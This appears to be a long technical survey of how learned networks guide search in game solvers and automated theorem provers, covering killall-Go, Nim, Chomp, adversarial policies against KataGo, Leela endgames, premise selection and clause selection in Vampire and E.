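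On 16 openings of three moves each, the solver visited 13.5 billion positions, compared with 62.1 billion for the same solver with a fixed network. The total time fell from about 12 days to under three. The gain was largest on hard openings, one of which took six hours instead of 39. Two of the easiest took slightly longer because the trainer had little time to help and occupied one of the nine graphics cards.

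In one position, the original network gave two winning white moves probabilities of 0.416 and 0.133. Without retraining, the solver used 1.48 billion visits on the first move. With retraining, the solver switched to the second move and needed only 136 million visits for the whole position.

These savings are measured against a solver that already had a trained network, so they don't show the total reduction in search from learning. Experts believe that White wins 7 × 7 killall-Go, but nobody had published a proof by late 2025, and both versions of the solver had failed to solve some of Black's other replies within a one-day limit.

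### Getting below the minimal tree

To make a proof much smaller than the minimal tree, a solver has to deal with many of the opponent's moves at once. The simplest way to do this is to recognise repeated positions. In the 1994 tests, this cut the minimal tree to about a quarter of its size in a chess search nine moves deep, and to about a ninth in a checkers search 15 moves deep. It helped less in Othello, where a move can flip many discs, so playing the same moves in a different order often leads to a different position.

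Solvers for Go can also reuse a proof when only part of the board is the same. If White can make a group safe in one corner, Black's moves elsewhere may make no difference, and the same proof covers all of them. The part of the board that matters is called a relevance zone. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving*, solved 10,000 killall-Go positions repeatedly, each time forbidding the proof to rely on some of the points it had used before. This reduced the average zone from 26.5 points to 22.8 on a 49-point board. A smaller zone matches more positions, but the experiment measured only the size of the zones, not the search they would save in a full proof.

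Under the Chinese rules of Go, a move may not recreate any earlier position of the whole board. The same arrangement of stones can therefore be won after one sequence of moves and lost after another, so a solver cannot safely reuse a stored result without further checks. Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, proved that a stored win usually carries over if the winner never has to create a position that has already occurred in the new game. The rule may still block the loser's moves, since that only leaves the loser with fewer options. The theorem has two further conditions, which their program, Sanko, can check quickly.

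On a 3 × 7 board, the theorem cut the search from 664 billion node expansions to 112 million, a factor of nearly 6,000. Sanko also uses a small learned model, which estimates who will win from 14 features of a position. The model reduced the search by a factor of 4.7 on a set of test positions. This comparison somewhat favours the theorem, because the theorem mainly restores the reuse of repeated positions that simpler rules would have allowed anyway, and because 14 features are very few compared with what a deep network can detect. Kharma and Schintke expect a stronger model to save much more.

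Even with both, the work grew about tenfold for every two or three points added to the board. Sanko solved 5 × 6 Go, which Black wins by four points, but a 6 × 6 proof would take an estimated 10¹⁴ expansions or more, about 50 days on a machine running 192 threads. In Jones's experiment, adding 17 cells to a Hex board increased the computation needed for perfect play only sevenfold. The games differ, but the gap gives some idea of how much more computation a proof takes than good play.

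Rules of thumb that work well in play can also make a proof impossible to find. Go players avoid filling their own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive. When Sanko tries to prove that one side wins, it normally skips most such moves for that side. This restriction prevented it from proving that Black wins by two on a board with one row of 12 points. The proof it found after the restriction was removed has Black fill an eye on move 31 and lose three stones. The sacrifice changes which positions can recur later, and Black's win depends on that change.

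The number of possible positions is a poor guide to the length of a proof. Gardner's minichess, played on a 5 × 5 board, has a search space of about the same order of magnitude as that of checkers. Yet *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) proves that the game is a draw with strategies short enough for a person to check by hand. Some lines end quickly because pawns promote after a few moves and checkmate soon follows.

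### A proof without any search

In Hex, a short argument proves that the first player can win on a board of any size. *On the Complexity of Connection Games* (2016) gives it in this form:

1. Hex cannot end in a draw, so one of the players must have a winning strategy.
2. Suppose it is the second player. The first player can then place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and follow the second player's strategy from that point on.
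3. If the strategy calls for the cell where the extra stone already stands, the first player places a stone somewhere else. An extra stone never hurts its owner in Hex.
4. The first player would therefore win as well. Both players cannot win, so the second player has no winning strategy and the first player must have one.

This argument is called strategy stealing. Like the colouring of the checkerboard, it works for a board of any size without search. But it does not identify any winning move, because the stolen strategy does not exist.

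Finding the winning moves in Hex still takes search. *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (2020) notes that researchers knew winning strategies only for boards up to 10 × 10. *Playing Games with Algorithms* lists finding a compact description of a winning strategy for all board sizes as an open problem.

Larger boards become manageable if the first player gets a head start. *On 3-terminal positions in Hex* (2025) constructs a win on the 11 × 11 board for a player who begins with two stones. The proof splits the board into two regions, establishes what the player can guarantee in each, and shows that these guarantees combine into a win. MoHex checks the smaller positions that result. Splitting the board avoids a single search of the whole board, which would have to combine every line of play in one region with every line in the other.

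## Nim, Go and chess endgames: where trained networks misjudge positions

In Nim, a short calculation shows which player can force a win and which moves to make, however large the board. Networks trained by self-play can fail to learn this calculation, and much stronger self-play programs for Go and chess also misjudge some positions.

### The solution to Nim

Two players face several heaps of counters. On each turn a player removes any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find the right move, write the heap sizes in binary and add each column without carrying. A column gives 0 if it contains an even number of 1s and 1 if it contains an odd number. The result is called the nim-sum. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5 it is 010:

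| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A player wins by always leaving a nim-sum of zero. When heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are written in binary, only the twos column has an odd number of 1s, and only the heap of 3 has a 1 in that column. Changing that digit turns 011 into 001, so the winning move takes two counters from the heap of 3 and leaves 1, 4 and 5.

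The method works because any move from a nim-sum of zero changes the digits of exactly one heap, which makes at least one column odd. From any other nim-sum, the player to move can restore zero. They find the leftmost odd column, choose a heap with a 1 there and flip that heap's digit in every odd column. This makes the heap smaller, since its leftmost changed digit goes from 1 to 0. The empty board has a nim-sum of zero, so the player who keeps restoring zero takes the last counter.

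### Self-play training on Nim

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) used AlphaZero's self-play loop to train networks to play Nim. The smallest board had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, and the larger boards added heaps of 11 and 13. The program ran between 50 and 100 simulations per move. The nim-sum gives the right answer for every position, so Zhou and Riis could check the networks' judgements exactly.

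| Heaps | Possible positions | Positions where the value network picked the right winner |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50%, the same as guessing |

The policy also got worse as the board grew. With five heaps it found winning moves far more often than a random choice would, but with seven it was barely better than random.

Even on the smallest board, the policy badly misjudged some positions. It gave the winning opening move a probability of 97.9%, but with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 it gave 97.4% to taking eight counters from the largest heap, when the only winning move is to take seven. A search of 4.2 million simulations tried the winning move only about nine times and never identified it as winning, although the whole game has just 3,840 positions. In one position on the six-heap board, the policy's four most probable moves all lost,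 but it gave them lower probabilities. There the search found the winning move within 65,536 simulations, which is still more than the number of positions in the game.

Zhou and Riis attribute the difficulty to parity, which is whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s. Each column of the nim-sum is a parity calculation. If one digit in a column is hidden, the others give no clue to the answer, whereas a chessboard with one corner hidden still gives some idea of who is winning. Neural networks usually learn by finding partial clues and refining them, and parity provides none. The self-play loop then stalls, because a value network that is no better than chance can't help the search find better moves for the policy to learn.

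They tested this explanation with two further experiments on five heaps. In one, they replaced the network with a table that stored a separate policy and value for each position. The table's policy was right about 80% of the time, roughly twice as often as the network's, while its values were about as accurate as the network's. This suggests that much of the policy's error came from the network. In the other experiment, each player could take counters only from their own heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training. This is weaker evidence that parity in particular was the difficulty, because the new strategy is simpler in every way.

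### Later work on Nim and Chomp

*Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024; revised 2026) proves that a restricted class of shallow networks cannot compute parity for inputs of every length. It also describes ways around this limit, such as giving the network the previous position as well as the current one. If the previous nim-sum was zero, the player only has to restore it to zero by looking at the heap that changed and finding another to adjust. In a test on the web page *NIM*, a network given only the current position stayed near chance, while one given both positions could learn this rule.

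The same remedy failed in Chomp. Players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board and removing it along with everything below and to the right. Whoever takes the top-left square loses. On a square board, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to the top-left one, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copying each of the opponent's moves in the other arm. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, found that a program trained by self-play made winning moves throughout their sample games on 9 × 9 and 10 × 10 boards.

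The program did much worse on boards that were not quite square. It played 60 test games on each of the 9 × 10 and 10 × 11 boards and opened every one with a losing move. When a winning move was available, it found one 61% of the time on the smaller board and 47% on the larger. Showing the network its three most recent positions reduced these figures to 48% and 46%. Kong and colleagues suggest that the method works in Nim because a move changes only one heap, whereas a move in Chomp can reshape much of the board.

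Kong and colleagues greatly improved performance by adding a perfect solver's answers to the training data. The new program played all 60 games perfectly on the 10 × 11 board and 34 of 60 on the 9 × 10 board. But when they tested it on 35 positions reached by random moves on the larger board, it chose a winning move in 29. In Connect Four, the same change raised the share of perfect moves from 79% to 85%, but the program still made at least one mistake in every test game.

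### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

KataGo is superhuman in ordinary games of Go, but a program that plays badly can beat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes training such a program with two changes to AlphaZero's training loop. The program played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first opponent trained to beat KataGo won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, by getting KataGo to pass when passing would end the game in a loss. A hand-written restriction on passing stopped this completely. The researchers then trained a second opponent against the protected version, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The second opponent exploited a more serious weakness. KataGo often misjudges the danger to a large group of its stones when the group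 forms a closed ring. It typically rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, sometimes until one move before it lost the ring.

The opponent still loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from its games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo program online.

The table shows how often trained opponents beat different versions of KataGo. It includes results from *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024).

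| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Games the opponent won |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022 | 1 million | 82% |
| 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, after training on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023, after training on ring positions | 100,000 | 18% |
| December 2023, after more of this training | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, after more of this training | 65,536 | 56% |

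More search lowered the opponent's win rate, but slowly. Going from 4,096 visits to 10 million takes about 11 doublings, each worth roughly 40 Elo points on average, compared with about 200 in ordinary games with smaller searches. If the value network rates the ring as safe, the search spends few visits on the line that leads to the ring's capture until the capture is close.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings, and later increased this share. Soon the original opponent could not win any of 50 games, even when KataGo was limited to 32 visits per move. But after the researchers trained the opponent further against the improved KataGo, the opponent began winning again with a slightly different version of the same method.

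Tseng and colleagues tried two stronger defences. The first alternated between training KataGo and training its opponent for nine rounds. KataGo learned to beat each earlier opponent, but the last one still won 42% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 visits. A new opponent, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's computation, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. This defence therefore helped most when KataGo also searched more.

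In the second, they replaced the convolutional network, which combines information from small areas of the board, with a transformer, which can connect distant points directly. A retrained opponent won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *ResTNet*, reported a better result from combining the two designs. On 24 prepared openings, the original opponent beat their mixed network in 24% of games and a purely convolutional one in 70%. But they did not retrain the opponent against the mixed network, and retraining had defeated every defence that Tseng and colleagues tried. The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, two years before KataGo began switching to transformers.

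Tseng and colleagues also found that an opponent could exploit the rule against recreating an earlier position, winning 91% of games at 512 visits. In a comment on *Beyond the Board: Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*, KataGo's developer explained that this rule almost never affects the best move, and that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same when the rule changed. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so a larger search corrects it more easily than the mistakes about rings.

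### Chess positions with a definite answer

Like the checkers database, chess endgame tablebases record the result of perfect play. They cover every position with up to seven pieces, so they provide an exact test of judgement in those positions. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) counts a move as an error if it worsens the tablebase result, for example by turning a win into a draw. By this measure, even the world's best players make errors in simple-looking endgames. Leela can look up positions in tablebases during a game, so its network doesn't have to judge them unaided.

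Positions with more pieces also have definite answers when one side has a forced win. Zhou and Riis examined three such positions with an older Leela network, and *Chess AI* (2021) examined a composed puzzle. In each case the policy ranked a wrong move above the correct one.

| Position | Probability of a wrong move | Probability of the winning move | Search needed to correct the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
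| Checkmate in two | 60.7% | 16.0% | 15 positions |
| Pawn endgame built to resemble Nim | 50.4% | 20.7% | a few positions |
| Checkmate in five | 35.9% | 16.5% | not found after a million |
| Composed puzzle | 15.8% | 7.4% | not found after 60 million |

In the pawn endgame, Leela's value function rated the winning move far above the others, so a very small search was enough. The last two failures can't be due only to the policy's ranking of the first move, because a search soon tries any move to which the policy gives a probability of 7% or more. In the puzzle, the winning line includes a sacrifice that looks bad until the whole checkmate is visible. The policy rated the wrong move about twice as likely as the winning one, but the search spent more than 12 times as much effort on the wrong move. Zhou and Riis note that a conventional alpha–beta search would find the checkmate in five almost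 instantly.

These examples show that Leela can miss a forced win even with a large search, but not how often this happens. The researchers chose them because they were difficult or instructive, and newer Leela networks are considerably stronger.

### Three causes of failure

Networks can misjudge positions because a pattern is hard for them to represent, because they were trained on too few examples of it, or because there is no known pattern to learn. Nim is the clearest case of a pattern that is hard to represent. Calculating the nim-sum makes search unnecessary, but the network did not learn to calculate it.

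KataGo's trouble with rings seems to come largely, though perhaps not entirely, from a lack of examples. Its developer pointed out that rings are rare in self-play and that what the network learns from ordinary fights does not carry over to them well enough. But KataGo remained vulnerable after training on many more of these positions, which human amateurs can learn to handle without much difficulty.

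Chomp on boards that are not square may be an example of the third cause. Mathematicians have studied the game since at least 1974 without finding a general rule for the winning moves. The solver that Kong and colleagues used works through every position that can arise. A 10 × 11 board has about 350,000 of these, and adding one row and one column multiplies the number by almost four. The network that played perfectly on this board still depended on this enumeration, because the solver had done it to produce the training data.

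Only the third cause is evidence of search that cannot be eliminated. A program that relies on its network may have to enumerate positions in Nim, but a person can work out the answer on paper without doing so, so the need for search comes from the network, not the game. The same applies to rings in Go, at least in the cases that amateurs find easy. In Chomp, no known method does much better than enumeration on large boards, though a pattern may still exist.

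### Whether other methods can find the missing patterns

Better network designs, step-by-step reasoning or the ability to write programs might overcome the failures in Nim and Go. The evidence for better designs is mixed. Adding the previous position to the network's input helped in Nim but not in Chomp, and using a transformer did not protect KataGo against a retrained opponent.

Parity should be much easier for a system that reasons in steps, because it can read the digits one at a time and remember only whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Riis proved that a network that builds up the nim-sum one heap at a time can play Nim correctly, but did not train one to do so. The network that Zhou and Riis trained already read its input in sequence and could in principle have kept such a tally. Having enough steps therefore does not guarantee that training will find the right procedure.

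A one-line program that computes the nim-sum would remove the difficulty in Nim, but none of the players in these experiments could write or run code. Current language models can easily write that program. However, the solution has been in print since 1901, so this shows that they can recall it, not that they could discover it from play.

AlphaGo's developers addressed a similar problem in Go, predicting how ladders would turn out, with a small hand-written search that supplied the results to its network. Rings would be harder to handle this way. According to KataGo's developer, the right move can depend on the ring's size, the empty points available to each group, whether the stones inside can survive and several other features, which combine in a very large number of ways.

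A program for Chomp is useful only if it improves on enumerating positions. Kong and colleagues' solver is a short program, but on a 20 × 21 board it would have to handle about 270 billion positions.

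## Choosing facts and inference steps in automated provers

Many automated theorem provers work in first-order logic, a formal language for statements such as "every X has property P" and "some X has property P". Such a prover starts from known facts, and a modern library contains hundreds of thousands of them. The prover then repeatedly picks an inference from a list that grows as it works. Researchers have trained neural networks to choose both the facts and the inferences.

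### How irrelevant facts multiply the search

The strongest first-order provers work by contradiction. They add the negation of the goal to the axioms and try to derive two statements that contradict each other. They first rewrite everything as clauses, which are simple statements joined by "or". "If X is a parent of Y, then X is an ancestor of Y" becomes "X is not a parent of Y, or X is an ancestor of Y". Suda (2025), in *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement*, describes saturation, the method that most of these provers then follow:

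1. Put all the clauses in a waiting list.
2. Take one clause from the list.
3. Combine it with the clauses taken earlier, in every way the inference rules allow, and add the conclusions to the list.
4. Stop on reaching a contradiction. Otherwise return to step 2.

Even a tiny problem can produce many useless conclusions. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (Opedal, Re and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a family of five. Terah is a parent of Abraham, Abraham is a parent of Ishmael and Isaac, and Isaac is a parent of Jacob. Under the example's two rules, a parent is an ancestor, and a parent of someone's ancestor is also that person's ancestor. Proving that Terah is an ancestor of Jacob takes three inferences, but a program that applies the rules in every possible way derives eight facts.

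The program can derive 25 more facts if we add three axioms that the proof does not need: ancestors are relatives, being relatives works in both directions, and relatives of relatives are relatives. Each of the five people is then a relative of all five, themselves included. This raises the total from 8 to 33, but the proof still takes three steps. If we also add the axiom that everyone's father is their parent, the program never runs out of conclusions, because it can go on to Terah's father, that man's father and so on.

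A mathematical library contains thousands of axioms, and an automated prover can combine conclusions drawn from different ones. *DeepMath* (Alemi, Chollet and colleagues, 2016) describes such provers as unusable with a very large number of facts unless something selects the relevant ones first.

### Ranking the facts in a library

Premise selection means choosing those facts before the search starts. Alemi and colleagues define the task as predicting which premises from a library are most likely to let a particular prover find a proof of a new conjecture within fixed limits on time and memory. The best premises for a machine may therefore differ from those a mathematician would cite. Earlier experiments had found that selectors with enough machine-made proofs to learn from did better without human proofs in their training data.

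A typical selector works as follows:

1. A network turns the text of the goal into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers.
2. It does the same for every available premise. The program stores these vectors, so it has to compute each one only once.
3. The program measures how closely the goal's vector points in the same direction as each premise's vector.
4. It passes on the premises with the highest scores.

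The usual measure in step 3 is cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. For a goal with vector (3, 4), a premise at (4, 3) scores 24/25, or 0.96, and one at (−4, 3) scores 0. Training pairs goals with premises from their known proofs and adjusts the network so that these pairs score higher than mismatched ones.

The mismatched examples need to be hard. When Alemi and colleagues trained on irrelevant premises that the network had wrongly ranked highly, the number of theorems proved from the top 16 premises doubled. In *LeanDojo*, Yang, Swope and colleagues (2023) found that their selector often confused the right premise with others from the same file, so they trained it on more of those. They also removed premises that a proof could not use because the library defines them later or in a file the theorem does not import. This reduced the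 candidates from about 130,000 to 33,000 on average, without any learning.

Using a separate vector for each premise makes ranking fast, but the network never processes the goal and the premise together. *Magnushammer* (Mikuła, Tworkowski and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses two stages. It selects 1,024 premises by comparing vectors, then runs the network on the goal paired with each of these and ranks them again. Magnushammer works with the proof assistant Isabelle, a program for writing proofs that a computer can check.

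In *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer*, Zhu, Clune and colleagues (2025) left out the second stage because it gave little benefit in early tests. A hammer is a tool that selects premises, sends the problem to an external prover and rebuilds any proof it finds inside the proof assistant. Their LeanHammer was the first general-purpose hammer for Lean. Its selector, LeanPremise, takes about a second on an ordinary processor and can rank lemmas the user has just written.

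The table compares these systems with earlier methods. The percentages come from different sets of theorems, so they are comparable only within a row.

| System | Premises in the library | Premises passed on | Theorems proved | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMath (Mizar) | about 147,000 | up to 1,024 | 67.9% | 65.1% with a nearest-neighbour method |
| Magnushammer (Isabelle) | 433,000 | up to 1,024 | 59.5% | 38.3% with Sledgehammer |
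| LeanDojo's ReProver (Lean) | 130,262 | 100 | 51.2% | 47.6% without selection |
| LeanHammer (Lean) | 265,348 | 16 or 32 | 30.1% | 26.3% with MePo |

DeepMath improved little on a method that found similar earlier theorems using hand-designed features. Its test theorems were also relatively easy, since automated provers had already proved all of them when given suitable premises. Magnushammer's gain over Sledgehammer, Isabelle's standard hammer, was much larger, and its trained ranking of premises accounts for the gain. Magnushammer also tries many proof commands with premise lists of different lengths, but when Mikuła and colleagues kept that procedure and ranked premises by a standard text-matching formula instead, the success rate was only 30.6%. About 4,000 training examples were enough for Magnushammer to overtake Sledgehammer.

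In ReProver, a language model reads the selected premises and proposes the next tactic, without an external prover. A version without premise selection relied on premise names learned in training. This worked fairly well because the Lean library contains blocks of similar theorems with nearly identical proofs. When Yang and colleagues tested only theorems whose proofs use at least one premise that no training proof uses, the success rate fell to 26.3% with selection and 23.2% without it.

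Selecting premises can sharply reduce the number of options at a single proof step. In LeanDojo's data, tactics that use premises use about two on average. There are about 550 million ways to choose two premises from about 33,000, but only 4,950 ways to choose two from 100. The reduction multiplies over a proof with several such steps, provided the right premises are among the 100.

### When a needed premise is missing

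If a selector ranks a necessary premise 33rd and passes only the top 32 to the prover, no amount of search will find a proof that depends on that premise. Giving a correct step a probability of zero in Levin tree search causes the same failure. If the prover runs out of inferences without finding a proof, this shows only that the goal does not follow from the premises it received, and the goal may still follow from the full library.

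Zhu and colleagues measured how much imperfect premise selection holds LeanHammer back by giving it the premises from the human proofs. It then proved 41.0% of 500 test theorems, compared with 30.1% using LeanPremise's choices and 16.9% using no premises from the library. LeanPremise therefore achieved a little over half of the possible gain. Even with the right premises, LeanHammer could not prove the other 59% of the theorems. Some needed induction or arithmetic, which its provers do not support, and others used features of Lean that it could not translate.

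The 32 premises that LeanPremise ranked highest included, on average, 72.7% of the premises in a human proof, which typically used about 12. If a proof needed all 12 and each had an independent 72.7% chance of being selected, all of them would be selected only about 2% of the time. The hammer succeeds much more often than that because misses are not independent, a theorem often has other proofs, and the prover can sometimes derive a missing fact.

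Irrelevant premises also hurt a prover, though less than missing ones do. In its standard configuration, LeanHammer proved only 12.0% of the theorems with premises from ReProver's selector, fewer than with none. ReProver trains its selector to find premises for the next tactic, not the whole proof, so many of its suggestions were presumably useless and took up search time.

A system can reduce the risk of missing a premise by trying premise lists of several lengths. Short lists keep the search small, and longer ones include facts that the ranking placed too low. With its best combination of networks, DeepMath proved 30.5% of the theorems from the top 16 premises, and trying lists of up to 64 raised this to 53.6%. Lists of up to 1,024 raised the total to 67.9%, only about one percentage point more than stopping at 512.

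Different selectors also miss different premises. Together, the methods that Alemi and colleagues tested proved 80.9% of the theorems, far more than any one did alone. LeanHammer tried four configurations with each of two selectors. It proved 33.3% of theorems with LeanPremise and 27.5% with MePo, an older selector that compares the symbols in goals and premises without any training. Together, the two selectors proved 37.6%. Running both takes about twice as much computation, but it can find proofs that a prover using only one selector's list would never find, even with more time.

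### Connection provers and rlCoP

Once the prover has its premises, it still has to search for a proof. leanCoP, whose core fits in seven lines of Prolog code, works backwards from the goal. To show that Terah is an ancestor of Jacob, it can apply the second ancestor rule in an extension step, which leaves two new goals: find someone whose parent is Terah, and show that this person is an ancestor of Jacob. A reduction step closes a branch when its current goal contradicts one higher up on the same branch. These steps build a tree called a connection tableau, and the proof is complete when every branch is closed.

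The prover could also keep applying the second rule without ever reaching a dead end, each time introducing another unknown person between Terah and Jacob. leanCoP avoids this by iterative deepening, in which it tries every tableau up to a certain depth before raising the limit. This guarantees that it will find a proof if one exists, but it must exhaust all the shallow attempts before trying a deeper one.

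Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues gave up this guarantee in *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving* (2018). Their system, rlCoP, uses Monte Carlo tree search and learns a policy and a value function from its own attempts, much as AlphaZero does. It runs 2,000 simulations before committing to each inference, and stops when it finds a proof or has used 200,000 inferences. The value function is trained on whether an attempt succeeded and how many inferences were left, rather than on who won a game.

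The program had no human proofs to learn from. It used decision trees instead of deep networks, because the networks of the time were slower and no more accurate on this data. The table gives results on 2,003 related problems from the Mizar library. The conventional prover is mlCoP, a version of leanCoP with iterative deepening.

| Prover | Limit on inferences | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 200,000 | 434 |
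| Tree search without learning | 200,000 | 770 |
| Conventional prover | 200,000 | 876 |
| Conventional prover | 4 million | 1,034 |
| Tree search with learned value only | 200,000 | 856 |
| Tree search with learned policy only | 200,000 | 1,087 |
| Tree search with both | 200,000 | 1,235 |

The figures for the learned versions are the best from 20 rounds of training. These versions practised on the problems in the table, so Kaliszyk and colleagues also trained the program on 29,272 problems and tested it on 3,252 others. The trained program solved 1,624 of the test problems, 42% more than the conventional prover's 1,143, with the same number of inferences. It solved 577 problems that the conventional prover missed, but failed on 96 that the conventional prover solved.

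Comparing the provers at equal numbers of inferences favours rlCoP, because guidance reduced its speed from about 64,000 inferences per second to 16,000. In the roughly 12 seconds that rlCoP needs for 200,000 inferences, the conventional prover could make about 800,000. But even with 2 million inferences, the conventional prover solved only 1,003 of the 2,003 problems, so rlCoP still has an advantage after accounting for its lower speed.

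### Learning from several proofs of one theorem

Later versions of rlCoP changed the calculus and the training. *Prolog Technology Reinforcement Learning Prover* (2020) introduced plCoP and found that the policy improved when it learned only from successful attempts, because failed ones added a lot of noise. *The Role of Entropy in Guiding a Connection Prover* (2021) added a graph neural network, which represents a formula by the links between its parts and gives the same result if the symbols are renamed.

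A search may find several proofs of the same theorem, and it is not obvious which the policy should learn. Zombori and Indruck (2025) compared several answers in *Partial Label Learning for Automated Theorem Proving*. Suppose a theorem has k known proofs and the policy gives the i-th one the path probability pᵢ. One method maximises the sum of these probabilities, on the grounds that any proof will do, but the proof that starts out most probable tends to end up with all the probability, even if it depends on steps that rarely help elsewhere. Another method pushes all the proofs towards equal probability, including awkward ones.

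The method that did best overall, Libra, minimises

−(1/k) Σ log pᵢ + log(1 − Σ pᵢ)

The first term falls as the known proofs become more probable, and the second falls as everything else becomes less probable. Together they raise the total probability of the known proofs while roughly preserving the ratios between them. For example, if two known proofs have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, training raises both and keeps the ratio near two to one.

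After five rounds on the 2,003 Mizar problems, Libra solved 1,205, compared with 1,059 for a baseline policy that imitated the search's visit counts. On a second set of 2,078 problems, the best method solved 647, compared with 507 for the baseline. Training on only the shortest proof of each theorem worked less well than training on all of its proofs. But part of the benefit may come from training directly on complete proofs instead of on the search's statistics, because three of the new methods also beat the baseline by about a fifth on arithmetic problems for which the search almost never found a second proof.

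With longer training, Libra solved 1,313 of the Mizar problems with a limit of 20,000 inferences per attempt. An earlier version of plCoP, which used fast decision trees, had solved 1,359 with a limit of 200,000. Zombori and Indruck chose the smaller limit because Libra's graph network is slow, so using a tenth of the inferences does not mean taking a tenth of the time.

### Choosing the next clause

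Saturation provers such as E and Vampire are much stronger than leanCoP, and learned judgement can guide a different choice in them. In step 2 of the saturation loop, the prover picks one clause from a waiting list that may contain many thousands. Most provers alternate between the oldest clause and the shortest. A perfect rule would pick only clauses that appear in the eventual proof, leaving almost no search.

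ENIGMA brought learned clause selection to the prover E. *Hammering Mizar by Learning Clause Guidance* (2019) describes a fast version that reduces each clause to a list of numerical features and scores it by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees. It learns from earlier successful proof searches, with the clauses used in the proof as positive examples and the other clauses E processed as negative ones. In *The Isabelle ENIGMA* (2022), the model chooses about half the clauses, and E's ordinary rules choose the rest in case the model is wrong.

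Clause selection is less dangerous than premise selection because it postpones clauses instead of removing them. Taking the oldest clause at regular intervals also ensures that no clause is postponed forever. A prover that relies on scores alone may never reach a clause it needs, because clauses with better scores can keep arriving.

Speed was the main obstacle to using neural networks for clause selection. According to *Improving ENIGMA-Style Clause Selection While Learning From History* (2021), the first group to combine modern networks with the prover E found them too slow to replace E's usual rules. A prover can generate thousands or even millions of clauses within seconds, and a network saves no time if it takes longer to judge a clause than the prover would take to process it. Chvalovský, Jakubův and colleagues (2019), in *ENIGMA-NG*, sped up the network by building its calculations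 into the prover's data structures. Suda's Deepire system scored clauses by their derivation history, which consists of the axioms and inference rules that produced them.

Suda's 2025 system for Vampire combines these ideas. A graph neural network processes the whole problem once, before the search begins. Two smaller networks then use its output to score each new clause, one from the clause's derivation and the other from its structure. They store their intermediate results, so a clause that shares parts with earlier ones takes less computation to score. On problems that both versions solved, the guided prover took on average 5.5 times fewer clauses from the waiting list than Vampire's default strategy.

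Suda limited the default and guided versions to 30 billion processor instructions each, about ten seconds, and counted the network's own work towards the limit. Although the network used over a third of this allowance, the best guided version solved 20% more of the unseen test problems than the default. The problems came from TPTP, a varied collection that researchers have built up over several decades. The default is faster on the easiest problems, because the guided version could not solve anything in roughly the first third of a second, while it was still loading and running its networks.

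In *Teaching Vampire New Tricks*, Chvalovský, Suda and Urban (2026) repeated the experiment on problems from three proof assistants, again comparing results at equal numbers of instructions. They trained a separate model for each source and tested it on 5,000 new problems.

| Source of the problems | Default strategy | With guidance | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mizar | 1,543 | 3,101 | 101% |
| Coq | 399 | 772 | 93% |
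| Isabelle | 2,178 | 2,715 | 25% |

The models seem to have learned skills quite specific to the source of their training problems. With one exception, a fully trained model did worse than the default strategy on problems from any other source. The exception was a model trained on TPTP that helped with Mizar problems, but this benefit disappeared when the researchers removed the Mizar problems that TPTP contains. Chvalovský and colleagues suspect that the models mostly learn to cope with how each source translates its statements into first-order logic, and learn less about proving theorems in general. A single model trained on all four collections performed 95% to 101% as well as the separate ones, but took 17 days to train.

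They also replaced hand-designed pruning rules with learned guidance. Vampire normally restricts which parts of a clause can be used in an inference, which shortens the search without ever ruling out a proof altogether. Without these restrictions, the share of TPTP problems solved by the default strategy fell from 55.3% to 40.4%. Training a model for the unrestricted version raised this to 61.3%, more than making up for the missing rules. With both the learned guidance and the restrictions, it solved 70.3%.

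### Shorter searches or more theorems

The guidance cut the number of clauses Vampire processed by a factor of 5.5 but increased the number of problems solved by only a fifth. Part of the difference arises because running the network takes time. The factor of 5.5 also excludes problems that only the guided version solved, where the reduction may have been much larger. In a longer run on all the TPTP problems, with about 39 seconds per attempt, the guided prover solved 49 problems that no system had been recorded as solving.

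A guide that greatly reduces search may prove few additional theorems, mainly because problems vary enormously in difficulty. Suppose a prover can visit a million nodes. With an effective branching factor of 2, it can complete a search to depth 18. A better guide that reduces the factor to 1.8 lets it reach depth 22. This guide cuts the work of searching to depth 18 by about 83%, but the only new theorems it can reach are those with proofs of 19 to 22 steps. If proof lengths are spread widely, there may be few of them.

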